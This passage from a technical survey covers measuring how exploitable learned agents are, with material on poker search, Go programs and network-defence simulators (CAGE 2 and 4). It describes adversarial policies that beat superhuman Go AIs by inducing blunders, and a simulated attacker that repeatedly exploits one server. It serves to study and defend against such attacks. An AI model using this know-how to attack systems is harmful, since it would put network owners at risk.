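Timbers and colleagues first tested ISMCTS-BR on opponents whose exact exploitability was known. The table gives figures for three crude limit hold'em policies, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, added over both seats.

| Frozen policy | Exact best response | Local best response | ISMCTS-BR |
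|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,330 | 2,310 | 2,270 |
| Choose at random | 8,800 | 5,690 | 7,960 |

ISMCTS-BR found 90% of the weakness of the random policy, while local best response found 65%. Local best response did slightly better against the player that always calls, because its assumption about the rest of the hand was correct for that player. In another limit hold'em test, ISMCTS-BR recovered only 89% of the exact value even against a very simple opponent, a player that always raises.

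The search did better against more sensible opponents in smaller games. In seven small versions of the card game Goofspiel and the pursuit game Scotland Yard, it recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the combined gap of players produced by an equilibrium-finding algorithm. The researchers stopped that algorithm after ten rounds so that the players would still be exploitable. With more rounds, the true gap approaches zero, and small errors become a large percentage of it. A search that recovers 95% of a large weakness may therefore recover a much smaller share of a well-trained defender's small remaining weakness.

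Results against Slumbot, a strong no-limit poker program, show how much even a good search can miss. ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a reconstruction of the 2016 version, more than the 750 that Slumbot would have lost by folding every hand. But another attacker, local best response, had already won 4,020 from the original program when it was restricted to checking and calling until the third betting round. Without that restriction it had won at most 763, presumably because it made poor early bets.

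### Trained adversaries in Go

Timbers and colleagues also trained attackers against two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself. In Go, the attacker won roughly 20% of games against the first version and 40% against the second. They concluded that the first version was less exploitable, even though it won only 23.25% of its games against the second.

That conclusion is doubtful on their own figures. A perfect Go player that takes each colour equally often wins at least half its games against anyone, counting a draw as half a win. If the reported rates average over both colours, 20% and 40% both fall below that minimum, and comparing them compares two failed searches. The researchers then started the attacker against AlphaZero with its look-ahead cut to one simulation per move, and raised the number in stages to the full 800. The attacker's win rate rose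 to around 90%. The earlier attacker, which started against the full-strength program, had missed this weakness.

An earlier version of the paper reports a similar failure in chess, where Timbers and colleagues could exploit a program from early in its training but not from later stages, because the attacker had too little signal to learn from. An attacker that loses every game gets the same reward whatever it tries, so it can't learn which moves were less bad. Network-defence rewards arrive at every step, which should help. But an attacker must complete a long chain of successful actions to cause the largest penalty in CAGE 2, and it may rarely do so early in training.

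Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, later trained adversaries against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, and won more than 97% of games at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human. The adversaries won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, though they did not play Go well in general. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

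KataGo's developers responded by training it on examples of the attack, which players call the cyclic attack because it involves a ring-shaped group of stones. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from hand-written positions of this kind, according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The new networks defended well against the original adversary, so a test that used only that adversary would have made the problem look largely solved.

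Wang and colleagues then resumed training their adversary against a defended network. After about 1,155 more GPU-days, it won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% when KataGo examined 100,000. By the strict measure, a 47% win rate still falls just short of the half that a perfect player would win. But the adversary plays Go badly by ordinary standards, so the defence had clearly not removed the weakness.

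Later networks had more than twice as much training against cyclic positions. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that newly trained adversaries beat these networks too, including the strongest one from the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. It also reports that a human expert could reproduce the attacks. So a defender that withstands every known attacker may still lose to one trained after its latest update.

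### Recent tests with exact answers

Researchers can measure how much a search misses only in games where they know the exact answer. Until recently, there were few such games beyond small poker games. Rudolph and colleagues list two dozen earlier papers on learning to play games with hidden information, and most of those that report exact exploitability use Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. They consider games this small a poor guide to large ones. A player in a small game meets the same few situations repeatedly and can learn precise probabilities for each, while a player in a large game mostly faces situations it has never seen.

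Their five larger games partly fill the gap. Over 7,000 training runs, they scored every resulting player with an exact best response, so a low exploitability score could not result from a weak search. Training results can also depend heavily on the random seed. In their three-by-three version of Dark Hex, a Hex game with hidden moves, several settings of one method found an exact equilibrium with some seeds and missed it with others.

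Newer work still measures exploitability in some games and only results against particular opponents in others. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of fast game simulators, gives exact exploitability for players trained by reinforcement learning in Kuhn and Leduc poker. Its figures for a player that moves at random, 0.4583 and 2.3736, match earlier published values, which is a useful check on the code. For its six other games, it reports results against a pre-trained opponent. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) measures exploitability in mid-sized games but uses head-to-head play in no-limit hold'em, where its program beat Slumbot. Beating Slumbot, which has known weaknesses, is a limited test of how exploitable the new program is.

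*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that learns to exploit weak opponents, and reports its winnings as a fraction of what an exact best response would win. The fraction has no units, so it can be compared across opponents with very different weaknesses. The paper also separates opponents used in training from those used only in testing.

Cyber-defence researchers could borrow this measure, but they would need to adjust it. In poker, two perfect players break even over both seats, so everything a best response wins comes from the opponent's mistakes. In a network game, however, the defender loses points even with optimal play. The attacker that holds the 80/20 defender to −33 achieves 33/36, or 92%, of the maximum damage but finds only half of the exploitability. The attacker that reaches −28 achieves 78% and finds none. A fairer fraction would first subtract the game value from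 both scores, giving 3/6 for the first attacker and a negative number for the second.

### Making the bound stronger

Additional computing raises the lower bound on exploitability only if it finds a stronger attacker than the previous best. Training an attacker for longer can achieve this, as it did against the defended KataGo networks, but it helps little if the attacker has settled on a poor plan.

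Varying the attacker's starting point is often more useful. In Go, staged training changed the outcome far more than the choice of AlphaZero version did. Training in network defence could be staged in a similar way, with the attacker first facing a defender that acts only every few steps, then one that acts more often. In CAGE 2, Palmer and colleagues used attackers that started from pre-trained networks, but needed extra rounds with attackers that started from random networks before training converged.

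Using several algorithms is better than using one because each can miss weaknesses that another finds. Local best response exploited Slumbot far more than ISMCTS-BR did but exploited the random player far less, and it would have been hard to predict both results from the algorithms alone. Hand-written attacks such as B-line also belong in the comparison because they take little compute to run, and a learned attacker that does less damage than B-line has clearly not learned the strongest attack available.

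It also helps to test the search on a defender with a known weakness before trusting its results. Timbers and colleagues found their crude poker players particularly useful while developing ISMCTS-BR, because they already knew what the search should find. A cyber-defence team could build a defender with a deliberate hole, such as one that never inspects a particular server, and check whether the attacker learns to exploit it. If the attacker doesn't, a low exploitability estimate for the real defender is little evidence that the defender is robust.

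Finally, researchers can plot the damage against the attacker's training effort instead of reporting a single final number. The curve shows how quickly the attacker learns to exploit the defender, which exploitability does not measure. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues compared a player that always folds, with an exact exploitability of 1, and a player from an early stage of an equilibrium-finding algorithm, with 1.01. The attacker took longer to learn to exploit the second player, even though the two values are almost identical. In network defence, a weakness that takes an hour to find is more urgent than one that takes a year.

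A curve that is still rising at the end of training shows that the bound is too low. A flat curve is harder to interpret, since the attacker may have found the worst attack or may be stuck, as the chess attackers were. The evidence is better when runs with many seeds, starting points and algorithms all level off at the same damage, though this still doesn't give an upper bound. Evaluators also need to report how much compute they used. Each ISMCTS-BR experiment used roughly 132 of Google's specialised AI chips, so a search on one desktop machine that finds nothing is a much weaker test.

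## When the game value and payoffs are only estimated

Exploitability measures how far a defender's payoff falls below the game value, but nobody knows that value for a realistic simulator. Researchers instead use the value of a *restricted game*, whose payoff table covers only the policies trained so far. They usually build the table with a *double oracle*, a loop that solves the table for an equilibrium mixture on each side, trains a response to each mixture, adds both responses to the table and repeats. The reported exploitability is then often the restricted game's value minus the defender's payoff against the newest attacker.

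### A new attacker changes the value too

Suppose researchers have trained D1, D2, A1 and A2 from the two-by-two example. The table's value is −30, and the defender that plays D1 and D2 with equal probability guarantees it. They then train a third attacker, A3, against which D1 scores −60 and D2 scores −25.

| Defender | Against A1 | Against A2 | Against A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always D1 | −10 | −40 | −60 |
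| Always D2 | −50 | −20 | −25 |
| D1 and D2 half the time each | −30 | −30 | −42.5 |
| D1 one third of the time, D2 two thirds | −36.67 | −26.67 | −36.67 |

With A3 in the game, no defender can guarantee −30. A defender that plays D1 with probability *p* gets −50 + 40*p* against A1 and −25 − 35*p* against A3. The two are equal at *p* = 1/3, where both are −36.67 and A2 does less damage. If these five policies are the whole game, its value is −36.67, and the half-and-half defender, which gets −42.5 against A3, has an exploitability of 5.83. Using the old estimate of −30 would give 12.5, because that estimate is 6.67 points too high.

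This is the earlier formula for the attacker's deviation gain, with the restricted value as the current payoff:

measured drop = exploitability + (restricted value − true value)

The formula assumes that the new attacker is an exact best response. Missing attackers make the restricted value too high, so the drop overstates exploitability. Missing defenders make the restricted value too low, so the drop understates it. Suppose A3 had not yet been trained and an undiscovered defender policy could hold both A1 and A2 to −25. The half-and-half defender would show no drop from −30, but its exploitability would be 5.

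In the CAGE 2 run by Palmer and colleagues, the restricted game had a value of −27.30, but a new attacker pushed the defending mixture down to −93.05, a drop of 65.75. After they added this attacker to the payoff table and solved the game again, the value was −29.75. If that is close to the true value, only about 2.5 points of the drop came from overestimating the game value, and the old mixture was exploitable by about 63.

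### A bracket around the true value

The two best responses also show how far off the restricted value could be. For any defender mixture *x* and attacker mixture *y*,

min over *a* of *u*(*x*, *a*) ≤ *v* ≤ max over *d* of *u*(*d*, *y*)

The left side is the worst-case payoff for *x*, which can't exceed *v* because exploitability is never negative. The right side is the best defence's payoff against *y*, which can't be less than *v* by the minimax theorem. The combined gap is the difference between the two sides.

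In the example, both defender policies score −30 against the attacker's equilibrium mixture from before A3 was added. The half-and-half defender's worst case is −42.5, so the true value lies between −42.5 and −30, and the defender's exploitability is between 0 and 12.5. After solving the table again with A3, the defender plays D1 one third of the time, and the attacker plays A1 with probability 7/15 and A3 with probability 8/15. The lower and upper bounds on the value are then both −36.67.

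The inequality holds for any pair of mixtures, so the two ends need not come from the same round of the double oracle. Researchers can keep the defender's highest worst-case payoff and its lowest best-response payoff from the whole run.

All of this requires exact best responses. A learned attacker may do less damage than the best one, which puts the lower end too high, and a learned defender may earn less than the best one, which puts the upper end too low. If training produced an attacker that used A2 and A3 equally often, the half-and-half defender would earn −36.25 against it, and the bracket from −36.25 to −30 would miss the true value of −36.67. Poor training can also make the bracket narrow, just as good mixtures can. If training found nothing better than A2, the bracket would shrink to the single point −30 and the run would appear to have converged.

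Palmer and colleagues trained additional responses against their next-to-last mixtures in CAGE 2. The strongest attacker held the defender to −29.5, and the strongest defender scored −27.8. A bracket built from those scores is only 1.7 points wide and just excludes their final estimate of the game value, −29.63. The 0.13-point discrepancy is far too small to mean anything, because each number has sampling error.

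### How many episodes a gap needs

Researchers estimate each payoff by averaging the total reward per episode over a finite number of episodes. If that reward has a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average is 20 divided by the square root of the number of episodes. A 95% interval is the average ±1.96 standard errors, which is about ±3.9 points with 100 episodes and ±1.2 with 1,000. Narrowing it to ±0.5 points requires about 6,100 episodes.

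A standard deviation of 20 is high but plausible for CAGE 2. Palmer and colleagues use 100 episodes for each entry in their table and report standard errors of 0.4 to 2.3 for fully trained responses, which correspond to standard deviations of 4 to 23 points per episode.

Exploitability is a difference between two payoffs, so its estimate is noisier than the estimate of either payoff. With 100 independent episodes behind each payoff, the interval in the example widens to ±5.5, and a tester could barely distinguish the true gap of 5.83 from zero. With 1,000 episodes each, the interval narrows to about ±1.8. In the CAGE 2 bracket above, the standard errors are 0.8 for the attacker's score and 1.5 for the defender's, so the bracket's width is 1.7 ± 3.3. That is compatible with no gap and with a gap of 5 points, half the penalty for a successful disruption.

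These intervals cover only random variation between evaluation episodes. Retraining with a new seed may produce a noticeably better or worse attacker, and running more episodes against the existing one can't measure that difference. Palmer and colleagues had one full-length run per setting and judged that collecting enough of them for a significance test would take too many resources, so they made ten shorter runs per setting instead.

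Choosing the strongest of several attackers introduces selection bias, which fresh test episodes are meant to remove. The table shows the average exaggeration when all the attackers are equally strong and the standard deviation is 20 per episode.

| Attackers compared | 100 episodes each | 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of attackers, and it nearly disappears if one of them is clearly the strongest, because chance then rarely changes which one scores highest. It matters most late in a double-oracle run, when the candidates are close in strength and the remaining gap is small. Palmer and colleagues' version of the loop is susceptible to this bias because it trains several responses per round and judges convergence by the best one.

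The usual interval around the winner's score is also wrong. From 100 episodes it is ±3.9, but an interval that has to hold for all 20 attackers at once is ±6.0. Scoring the winner on fresh episodes makes the usual interval valid. Without them, selection overstates the damage and weak attacker training understates it, but the two errors may not cancel.

### From payoff errors to a flawed equilibrium

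Errors in the table also affect which mixtures the solver returns. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Pérolat and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard result. If no estimated payoff is off by more than τ, an exact equilibrium of the estimated table is a 2τ-equilibrium of the true one, so neither player can gain more than 2τ by switching to another policy in the table.

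The estimates can understate the payoff from switching by up to τ and overstate the current mixture's payoff by up to τ, so the two errors add up to at most 2τ. The same bound applies to exploitability. The estimated value is within τ of the true value, and the defender's true worst case is at most τ below its estimated one, so within the table the defender falls at most 2τ below the true value.

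Solvers are often approximate too, and *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) extends the bound to that case. If a player could still gain γ in the estimated table, they could gain at most 2τ + γ in the true one. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) explain in their survey, *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, that every equilibrium of the true game appears among the approximate equilibria of the estimated one. Some of those approximate equilibria will not be exact in the true game, but all will be close to exact.

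The bound is weak because it depends on τ, the largest error anywhere in the table, even if that error is in the payoff for two policies that neither player would ever use. For example, a zero-sum table might have 21 policies on each side, with 100 episodes per pairing and a standard deviation of 20. Each interval then has to be about ±7.7 for all 441 payoffs to be inside their intervals at once with 95% confidence. This makes the bound about 15 points, half the size of the estimated game value in CAGE 2.

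### Counting only the errors that matter

Lanier and colleagues replace the largest error with an average weighted by the opponent's equilibrium mixture. Let *x* and *y* be the mixtures that the solver returns, and let *e*(*d*, *a*) be the estimated payoff minus the true one. In a zero-sum table with an exact solver, their lemma becomes:

defender's deviation gain ≤ 2 × max over *d* of Σ *y*(*a*) |*e*(*d*, *a*)| ≤ 2τ

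attacker's deviation gain ≤ 2 × max over *a* of Σ *x*(*d*) |*e*(*d*, *a*)| ≤ 2τ

The first sum runs over attacker policies and the second over defender policies. The argument is the same as for the standard bound, except that the defender's payoff from any switch is an average over the attackers in *y*, so an error against an attacker not in *y* can't change it. An approximate solver adds its remaining error to each bound. The original lemma also covers games that aren't zero-sum, where each player has a separate payoff table.

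Adding the defender policy D3 from earlier to the three-attacker game shows the difference. D3 gets −60 against A1 and −30 against A2, and we assume it gets −35 against A3. It is 10 points worse than D2 against every attacker, so the equilibrium doesn't change. The defender still uses only D1 and D2, and the attacker only A1 and A3.

Suppose the simulation gives −5 for D3 against A2 instead of −30, and every other payoff is exact. The largest error is 25, so the standard bound is 50 points, which is the full range of payoffs in the game. Both weighted bounds are zero because the players use neither D3 nor A2. Zero is correct, since the solver returns the true equilibrium.

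The result is different when the simulation gives a payoff of −5 instead of −20 for D2 against A2, an error of 15. The defender's bound is still zero because the attacker doesn't use A2. But the defender uses D2 two thirds of the time, so the attacker's bound is 2 × 2/3 × 15 = 20. That is lower than the standard bound of 30 but still far above the true gain of zero.

Lanier and colleagues also give a sharper bound that keeps the signs of the errors. A player can gain by switching only if the table understates the payoff from the switch or overstates the payoff from the current mixture. Here, A2 looks 10 points weaker than it is against the defender's mixture, so the sharper bound is 10. If the error had made A2 look stronger, the sharper bound would be zero. Tables often overstate the current mixture's payoff, because solvers tend to select policies whose scores happened to be too good.

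The weighting also shows which pairings need simulating. A player's gain depends on how each of its policies does against the policies that the opponent uses. With *n*_D and *n*_A policies in the table, of which the equilibrium uses *s*_D and *s*_A, the number of pairings that matter is

*B*\* = *n*_D *s*_A + *n*_A *s*_D − *s*_D *s*_A

In the three-by-three example this is 6 + 6 − 4 = 8, so only the pairing of D3 against A2 can be left out. More pairings can be left out in large tables whose equilibria use few policies. In a 21-by-21 table, an equilibrium with two policies per side needs 80 of the 441 pairings, while one with twelve per side needs 360.

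### A certificate without the true payoffs

The bounds above contain the errors themselves, which nobody knows outside a test game. Lanier and colleagues therefore derive a certificate that uses only simulated payoffs. It assumes that every pairing nobody has simulated would be as good as possible for the player considering a switch. For the attacker, that means maximum damage. The certificate is

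(larger of the two players' gains under this assumption) + 2ζ + (solver error)

where ζ is a confidence radius for the simulated payoffs:

ζ = σ √(2 [ln(4 *n*_D *n*_A / δ) + ln log₂(2*m*)] / *m*)

Here σ measures the noise per episode, *m* is the smallest number of episodes run for any simulated pairing, and δ is the accepted probability of error. The method requires simulated payoffs for every pairing of policies that the two mixtures use. Without them, the current payoff must be calculated pessimistically, which loosens the certificate.

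Suppose nobody had simulated D2 against A2 in the example, and the lowest possible payoff is −60. The certificate would use −60 for that pairing, so A2 would appear to hold the defender to −53.33 instead of −36.67, and the certified gap would include a gain of 16.67. If the missing pairing were D1 against A2, using −60 would put the defender's payoff against A2 at −33.33. A2 would still do less damage than the attacker's current mixture, so the certificate wouldn't need that simulation.

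An interval of radius ζ is wider than an ordinary confidence interval because it covers every payoff at once and remains valid however many episodes the tester decides to run. An ordinary interval is valid only if the tester fixed the number of episodes in advance. That condition fails when the tester keeps simulating until the gap looks small, or when an algorithm uses early results to decide what to simulate next.

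This protection can make the certificate much larger than the actual exploitability. Lanier and colleagues tested the certificate on three synthetic 21-by-21 games with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. It held in all 48 runs. But with four episodes per pairing, it averaged about 0.94 on two of the games and 0.52 on the third, while average exploitability was between 0.017 and 0.062. Part of the excess came from relevant pairings that the runs had missed. The table shows what remains once all 80 relevant pairings have been simulated, ignoring solver error.

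| Certified gap, as a share of the payoff range | Episodes per pairing | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 4 | 320 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 1,280 |
| 0.10 | 101 | 8,080 |
| 0.05 | 408 | 32,640 |

Simulating the whole table with four episodes per pairing would take 1,764 episodes. For a noisier game with a standard deviation of 20 points per episode, the same formula gives a floor of about 20 points from 100 episodes per pairing and 6.4 points from 1,000. By that standard, researchers can certify very little from the 100-episode averages common in this field.

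The paper's bounds that are four to six times tighter than the standard one require access to the true payoffs, as the paper acknowledges by calling them diagnostics. Its certificate that doesn't require the true payoffs is much looser. The paper's conclusion merges these two results by describing its bounds as both tighter and usable without the true payoffs.

The certificate also covers only policies in the table, and more simulation can't remove that limit. Before anyone trained A3, researchers could have measured all four payoffs in the two-by-two game perfectly and certified a gap of zero for the half-and-half defender. A3 would still have pushed that defender to −42.5. A small certified gap shows that the researchers solved their table well, but searching for attackers outside the table is a separate task.

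### Regret-weighted payoff sampling

Tables become expensive as they grow. When each side has 20 policies, adding one more to each creates 41 new pairings, or 4,100 episodes at 100 per pairing. Regret-weighted payoff sampling, the method that Lanier and colleagues propose, simulates the pairings most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicts the rest. It works as follows in each round of the double oracle:

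1. Describe each policy by a short list of numbers. One option is to show it a fixed set of 32 situations and record the average and spread of its outputs. A simpler option is to give each policy an identifying tag.
2. Train three small neural networks to predict payoffs from the descriptions of the two policies. Each network learns from a different random resample of all the payoffs simulated so far, including those from earlier rounds. Their average is the prediction, and their disagreement measures its uncertainty.
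3. Create 32 plausible versions of the table. Each keeps the simulated payoffs, draws the others at random around their predictions and includes a random 80% of the policies. Solve every version, which takes very little computing compared with running the simulator.
4. Average each player's equilibrium mixture over the 32 solutions, then blend it with a mixture that uses every policy equally, which gets a weight of 25%.
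5. Score each pairing that nobody has simulated by multiplying the defender policy's weight, the attacker policy's weight and the uncertainty of the prediction.
6. Simulate the pairing with the highest score 85% of the time and a random pairing 15% of the time. Retrain the networks after each third of the budget.
7. When the budget runs out, fill the remaining gaps with predictions and solve the table.

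A pairing with blended weights of 0.4 and 0.3 and an uncertainty of 5 points scores 0.6. A pairing with weights of 0.05 each and an uncertainty of 20 points scores 0.05, even though its payoff is less certain. The blending in step 4 keeps a policy's weight above zero even when all 32 solutions wrongly give it zero weight.

The random choices in step 6 protect against a different mistake. Two attackers can behave identically in the 32 test situations and very differently elsewhere. If one is weak and has been tested often, the networks will predict that the other is weak too, and selection by score may never pick it for simulation. Lanier and colleagues prove that any deterministic rule based only on the descriptions and past payoffs can miss a damaging attacker in this way. Random choices made little difference in their tests, but those games contained no such attacker.

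They compared the method with random sampling on two of the synthetic games, allowing each to simulate about 5% of the table per round. After twelve rounds, exploitability was 0.024 in the first game and 0.082 in the second with regret-weighted sampling, and 0.113 and 0.293 with random sampling and no prediction model. The predictions accounted for 62% of the improvement and the scoring rule for the rest. Simulating every pairing took about three times as many episodes and resulted in exploitability of 0.036 and 0.045. This was not significantly different from regret-weighted sampling in the first game, but it was clearly better in the second, where the equilibrium uses twelve policies on each side.

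## Results on network-defence simulators

Researchers were training attackers and defenders against each other in security games before the CAGE Challenges began. Two 2019 papers used a double oracle with learned responses. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* used it to decide which alerts a security team should investigate first, and *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* used it for a defender that keeps changing a system's configuration so that an intruder's knowledge goes out of date. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* stops training when neither player's new response improves on its current mixture. With learned responses, that rule can stop training far too early, as later happened in CAGE 2.

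In 2022 and 2023, Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler modelled intrusion response as a game, trained both players through self-play and tracked approximate exploitability during training. They plotted it in simulation and on a digital twin, an emulated copy of a network that runs real attacks and responses, and concluded that the learned policies came close to an equilibrium. In their first game, the defender decides only when to act, so good responses are much easier to find than in CAGE 2.

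### CAGE Challenge 2

The most detailed measurements come from Palmer and colleagues, who ran a double oracle on CAGE 2 and CAGE 4. Both challenges use CybORG (the Cyber Operations Research Gym), a simulator in which agents attack or defend a virtual network one action at a time. The CAGE 2 network has user, enterprise and operational subnets, and the attacker must work through the first two to reach the factory's server in the third. Each episode lasted 100 steps.

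The defenders used two public algorithms. One was Cardiff University's winning CAGE 2 entry, without the selector that recognised the scripted attackers. The other, from the company Cybermonic, represents the network as a graph of connected machines. The defenders and attackers all learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. The attackers also had action masking, which hides moves that are currently impossible.

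Removing the selector only slightly worsened the Cardiff defender's scores against the scripted attackers, B-line and Meander. After retraining as a single policy on both, it scored −16.85 and −14.74, compared with −16.6 and −13.76 for the competition entry. Those losses are about half the estimated game value of −30. Yet Palmer and colleagues found every version of the Cardiff defender highly exploitable once they trained attackers against it.

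Training one response for 5 million steps took about a day. In early trials, defenders often improved sharply only after 1.5 to 2.5 million steps. To save time, the researchers trained most responses for just 1.5 million steps, starting from pre-trained networks. These networks were at first generalists from earlier runs, but in later rounds they were increasingly policies from the player's own current mixture. Many attackers therefore started from policies that the defender had already trained against.

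In rounds 11 to 20, neither side found a response that significantly improved on the restricted game's value, so the run had converged by the usual rule. The researchers then trained one attacker from a random start for the full 5 million steps, and it pushed the defending mixture from −27.30 down to −93.05. If they had stopped at round 20, they would have reported a deviation gain near zero.

The defender recovered nearly all of the loss as soon as the new attacker was added to the payoff table, mainly by reweighting the policies in its mixture. It apparently already had policies that could handle this attack, but had given them too little weight because no earlier attacker had made them necessary.

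### Short and full-length training

Palmer and colleagues then trained further responses against the mixtures from round 22. The table gives the defender's payoff, with standard errors from 100 evaluation episodes per response. The short runs start from pre-trained networks and the full ones from random networks. Reward shaping adds temporary bonuses to the reward to aid training.

| New response | Training | Without shaping | With shaping |
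|---|---|---|---|
| Cybermonic defender | Short, ten runs | −38.3 ± 2.7 | −29.8 ± 1.2 |
| Cybermonic defender | Full, one run | −29.5 ± 1.7 | −27.8 ± 1.5 |
| Cardiff defender | Full, one run | −31.2 ± 2.3 | −30.3 ± 1.5 |
| Attacker | Short, ten runs | −24.2 ± 0.5 | −24.7 ± 0.4 |
| Attacker | Full, one run | −28.6 ± 0.4 | −29.5 ± 0.8 |

The short attackers did about 5 points less damage than the attacker mixture they were supposed to improve on. The full-length attackers did 4 to 5 points more damage than the short ones. The quiet stretch between rounds 11 and 20 came from searches like those that produced the short attackers, so it is weak evidence that the defender was safe.

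Palmer and colleagues conclude that the generalist network was a poor starting point against an advanced defender. That is plausible, but the full runs were also more than three times as long, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the starting network from that of run length. In an earlier trial, most of the strongest responses combined pre-trained networks with shaping, but two notably strong attackers, in rounds 2 and 7, used shaping and started from random networks. Teams that use pre-trained networks to save time would benefit from keeping some random starts in every round.

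Even the full-length attackers only roughly matched the final estimate of the game value, −29.63. This is the best evidence that the final CAGE 2 mixture is hard to exploit, but it comes from only two training runs. One run had been enough to overturn the result of the previous ten rounds, and a third or fourth might overturn this one.

### What reward shaping changed

Shaping gives an attacker a bonus for progress through the long chain of actions that leads to the largest penalties in CAGE 2. For a move from situation *s* to situation *s*′, the bonus is

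bonus = τ × (γ × Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*))

where Φ is the *potential*, a rough score for how promising a situation is, γ discounts the future and τ sets the size of the bonus. Palmer and colleagues build the potential from the value functions of earlier policies, meaning the estimates of future reward that those policies learned in training. They put the estimates on a common scale and average them using the current mixture's weights.

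With τ and γ both equal to 1, an attacker that moves from a potential of 0.2 to one of 0.7 gains a bonus of 0.5, and it loses 0.5 if it moves back. It can't accumulate bonuses by cycling between states, so a best response to the shaped reward is also a best response to the true reward.

The proof requires the same γ in the bonus and in the rest of training. Palmer and colleagues used 1 for the bonus and list 0.99 for training, so the proof doesn't quite cover their runs. The payoffs in the table are still valid, because a trained attacker gives a lower bound on exploitability however it learned.

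Shaping raised the average payoff in the short defender runs from −38.3 to −29.8. Averaging the value functions worked better than using most of them separately, which gave payoffs between −34.0 and −29.4. In the short attacker runs, shaping added half a point of damage, which was not statistically significant. In the full-length runs, all the differences were about one standard error or less. Shaping therefore reduced the training needed to get good defenders but did little to strengthen the search for attackers, on which the exploitability estimate depends.

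### How the strongest attack worked

The attacker that reduced the public Cybermonic defender to −117.82 spent the first five steps going after one user machine, User2. Control of User2 revealed the address of the server Enterprise1. During those five steps, the defender set up decoys on a different enterprise server. The attacker then repeatedly hit Enterprise1 with BlueKeep and EternalBlue, two exploits that give full control of a Windows machine in a single step, and kept retaking the server after the defender restored it.

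The attacker had full control of Enterprise1 on 59.68% of steps. The defender loses one point for each of these steps, which accounts for about 60 points of its loss. Penalties for using Restore presumably make up much of the rest. The attacker did not need to disrupt the factory to cause this loss.

The final mixture mostly confined the same attacker to the user subnet and lost only 21.96 points. The two defenders differed most clearly in how they treated User2 once the attacker fully controlled it. Of the public defender's actions on that machine, 89% set up decoys and 9% restored it. A decoy may catch the next attack but doesn't remove an intruder. Of the mixture's actions there, 72% examined the machine and 25% restored it.

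The mixture also spent 5.66% of its steps on the operational subnet, compared with 0.02% for the public defender. This attacker never threatened that subnet, so those steps were wasted here, but they are a sensible precaution when the attacker is unknown.

All the policies in the final mixture use the same Cybermonic algorithm as the public defender, so the weakness was not built into the algorithm. Palmer and colleagues attribute the difference to the opponents used in training.

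### The mixture and its members

At round 22 the defender's mixture contained five policies, with weights of about 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The final mixture contained no Cardiff policies. Most Cardiff policies were *weakly dominated*, meaning that some other policy did at least as well against every attacker in the table and better against at least one. Several Cybermonic policies were too. Deleting such policies would save simulation time, but a deleted policy may be the best answer to an attacker trained later, so Palmer and colleagues recommend rechecking deleted policies from time to time.

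The Cybermonic policy from round 14 is the member that loses about 99 points when it plays alone, and it loses them to one of the full-length attackers. Palmer and colleagues don't say whether another member would do better alone.

### CAGE Challenge 4

CAGE 4 also runs in CybORG but has a more segmented network. The network supports a military operation in which a base station coordinates drones, and the attacker tries to disrupt that station. Five defenders share a reward. Four guard the restricted and operational zones of two deployed networks, and the fifth guards the headquarters network. New intruders can appear during an episode when a simulated user opens a phishing email or visits a compromised service.

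Palmer and colleagues started with the public Cybermonic team and a set of attackers that had trained against it for 5 million steps. In each of the next five rounds, they trained two responses per side from pre-trained networks for 2.5 million steps, one with shaping and one without. A sixth round used random starts and 5 million steps.

| Stage | Defenders' payoff |
|---|---|
| Public team against the first attackers | −448.24 |
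| Public team against new attackers, without and with shaping | −492.33 and −484.31 |
| New teams against the first attackers, without and with shaping | −378.27 and −368.76 |
| Restricted game's value after one round | −408.67 |
| Restricted game's value after five rounds | −412.7 |
| Final restricted game's value | −411.91 |

In the first round, the attackers' deviation gain was 44.09 and the defenders' was 79.48, for a combined gap of 123.57. The first attackers had already trained at full length against this frozen team, yet they scored at least 44 points below the best possible attack. Another 2.5 million training steps, starting from pre-trained networks, were enough to gain those points.

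Measured against the final value, the public team's exploitability in CAGE 4 was at least about 80 points. The corresponding figure for the public CAGE 2 defender was 88, but the two games have very different reward scales. Eighty points is about a fifth of the loss under optimal play in CAGE 4, while 88 points is about three times the loss under optimal play in CAGE 2.

The value barely changed after the first round. Palmer and colleagues trace this to one action, blocking traffic into a zone. The public team rarely used it in the restricted and operational zones, where successful attacks cost most. The new teams used it much more often, and the public team's weight in the mixture fell to zero.

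Blocking traffic may solve most of the problem in such a segmented network, leaving attackers little to discover. But the attackers may also have been too weak to find a way around it. The two full-length attackers levelled off after 2 million steps and did less damage than the attacker mixture already available, so neither was a best response. The intruders in CAGE 4 also learned separately, each from its own observations, and would have struggled to discover an attack that requires several of them to coordinate. Random starts produced no surprise like the one in CAGE 2, which is mildly reassuring.

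### Before-and-after figures in two simulators

*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a poster on the same line of research, reports the attacker's deviation gain at the start and end of training in CAGE 2 and in PrimAITE. PrimAITE, a simulator from a UK defence research programme, models a network's machines, services and traffic. The PrimAITE attacker was trained with a genetic algorithm, which tries many candidate attackers, keeps the most successful and varies them to produce the next generation.

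| Simulator | Attacker's training method | Initial gain | Final gain | Reduction stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 | PPO | 39.52 | −12.50 | 132% |
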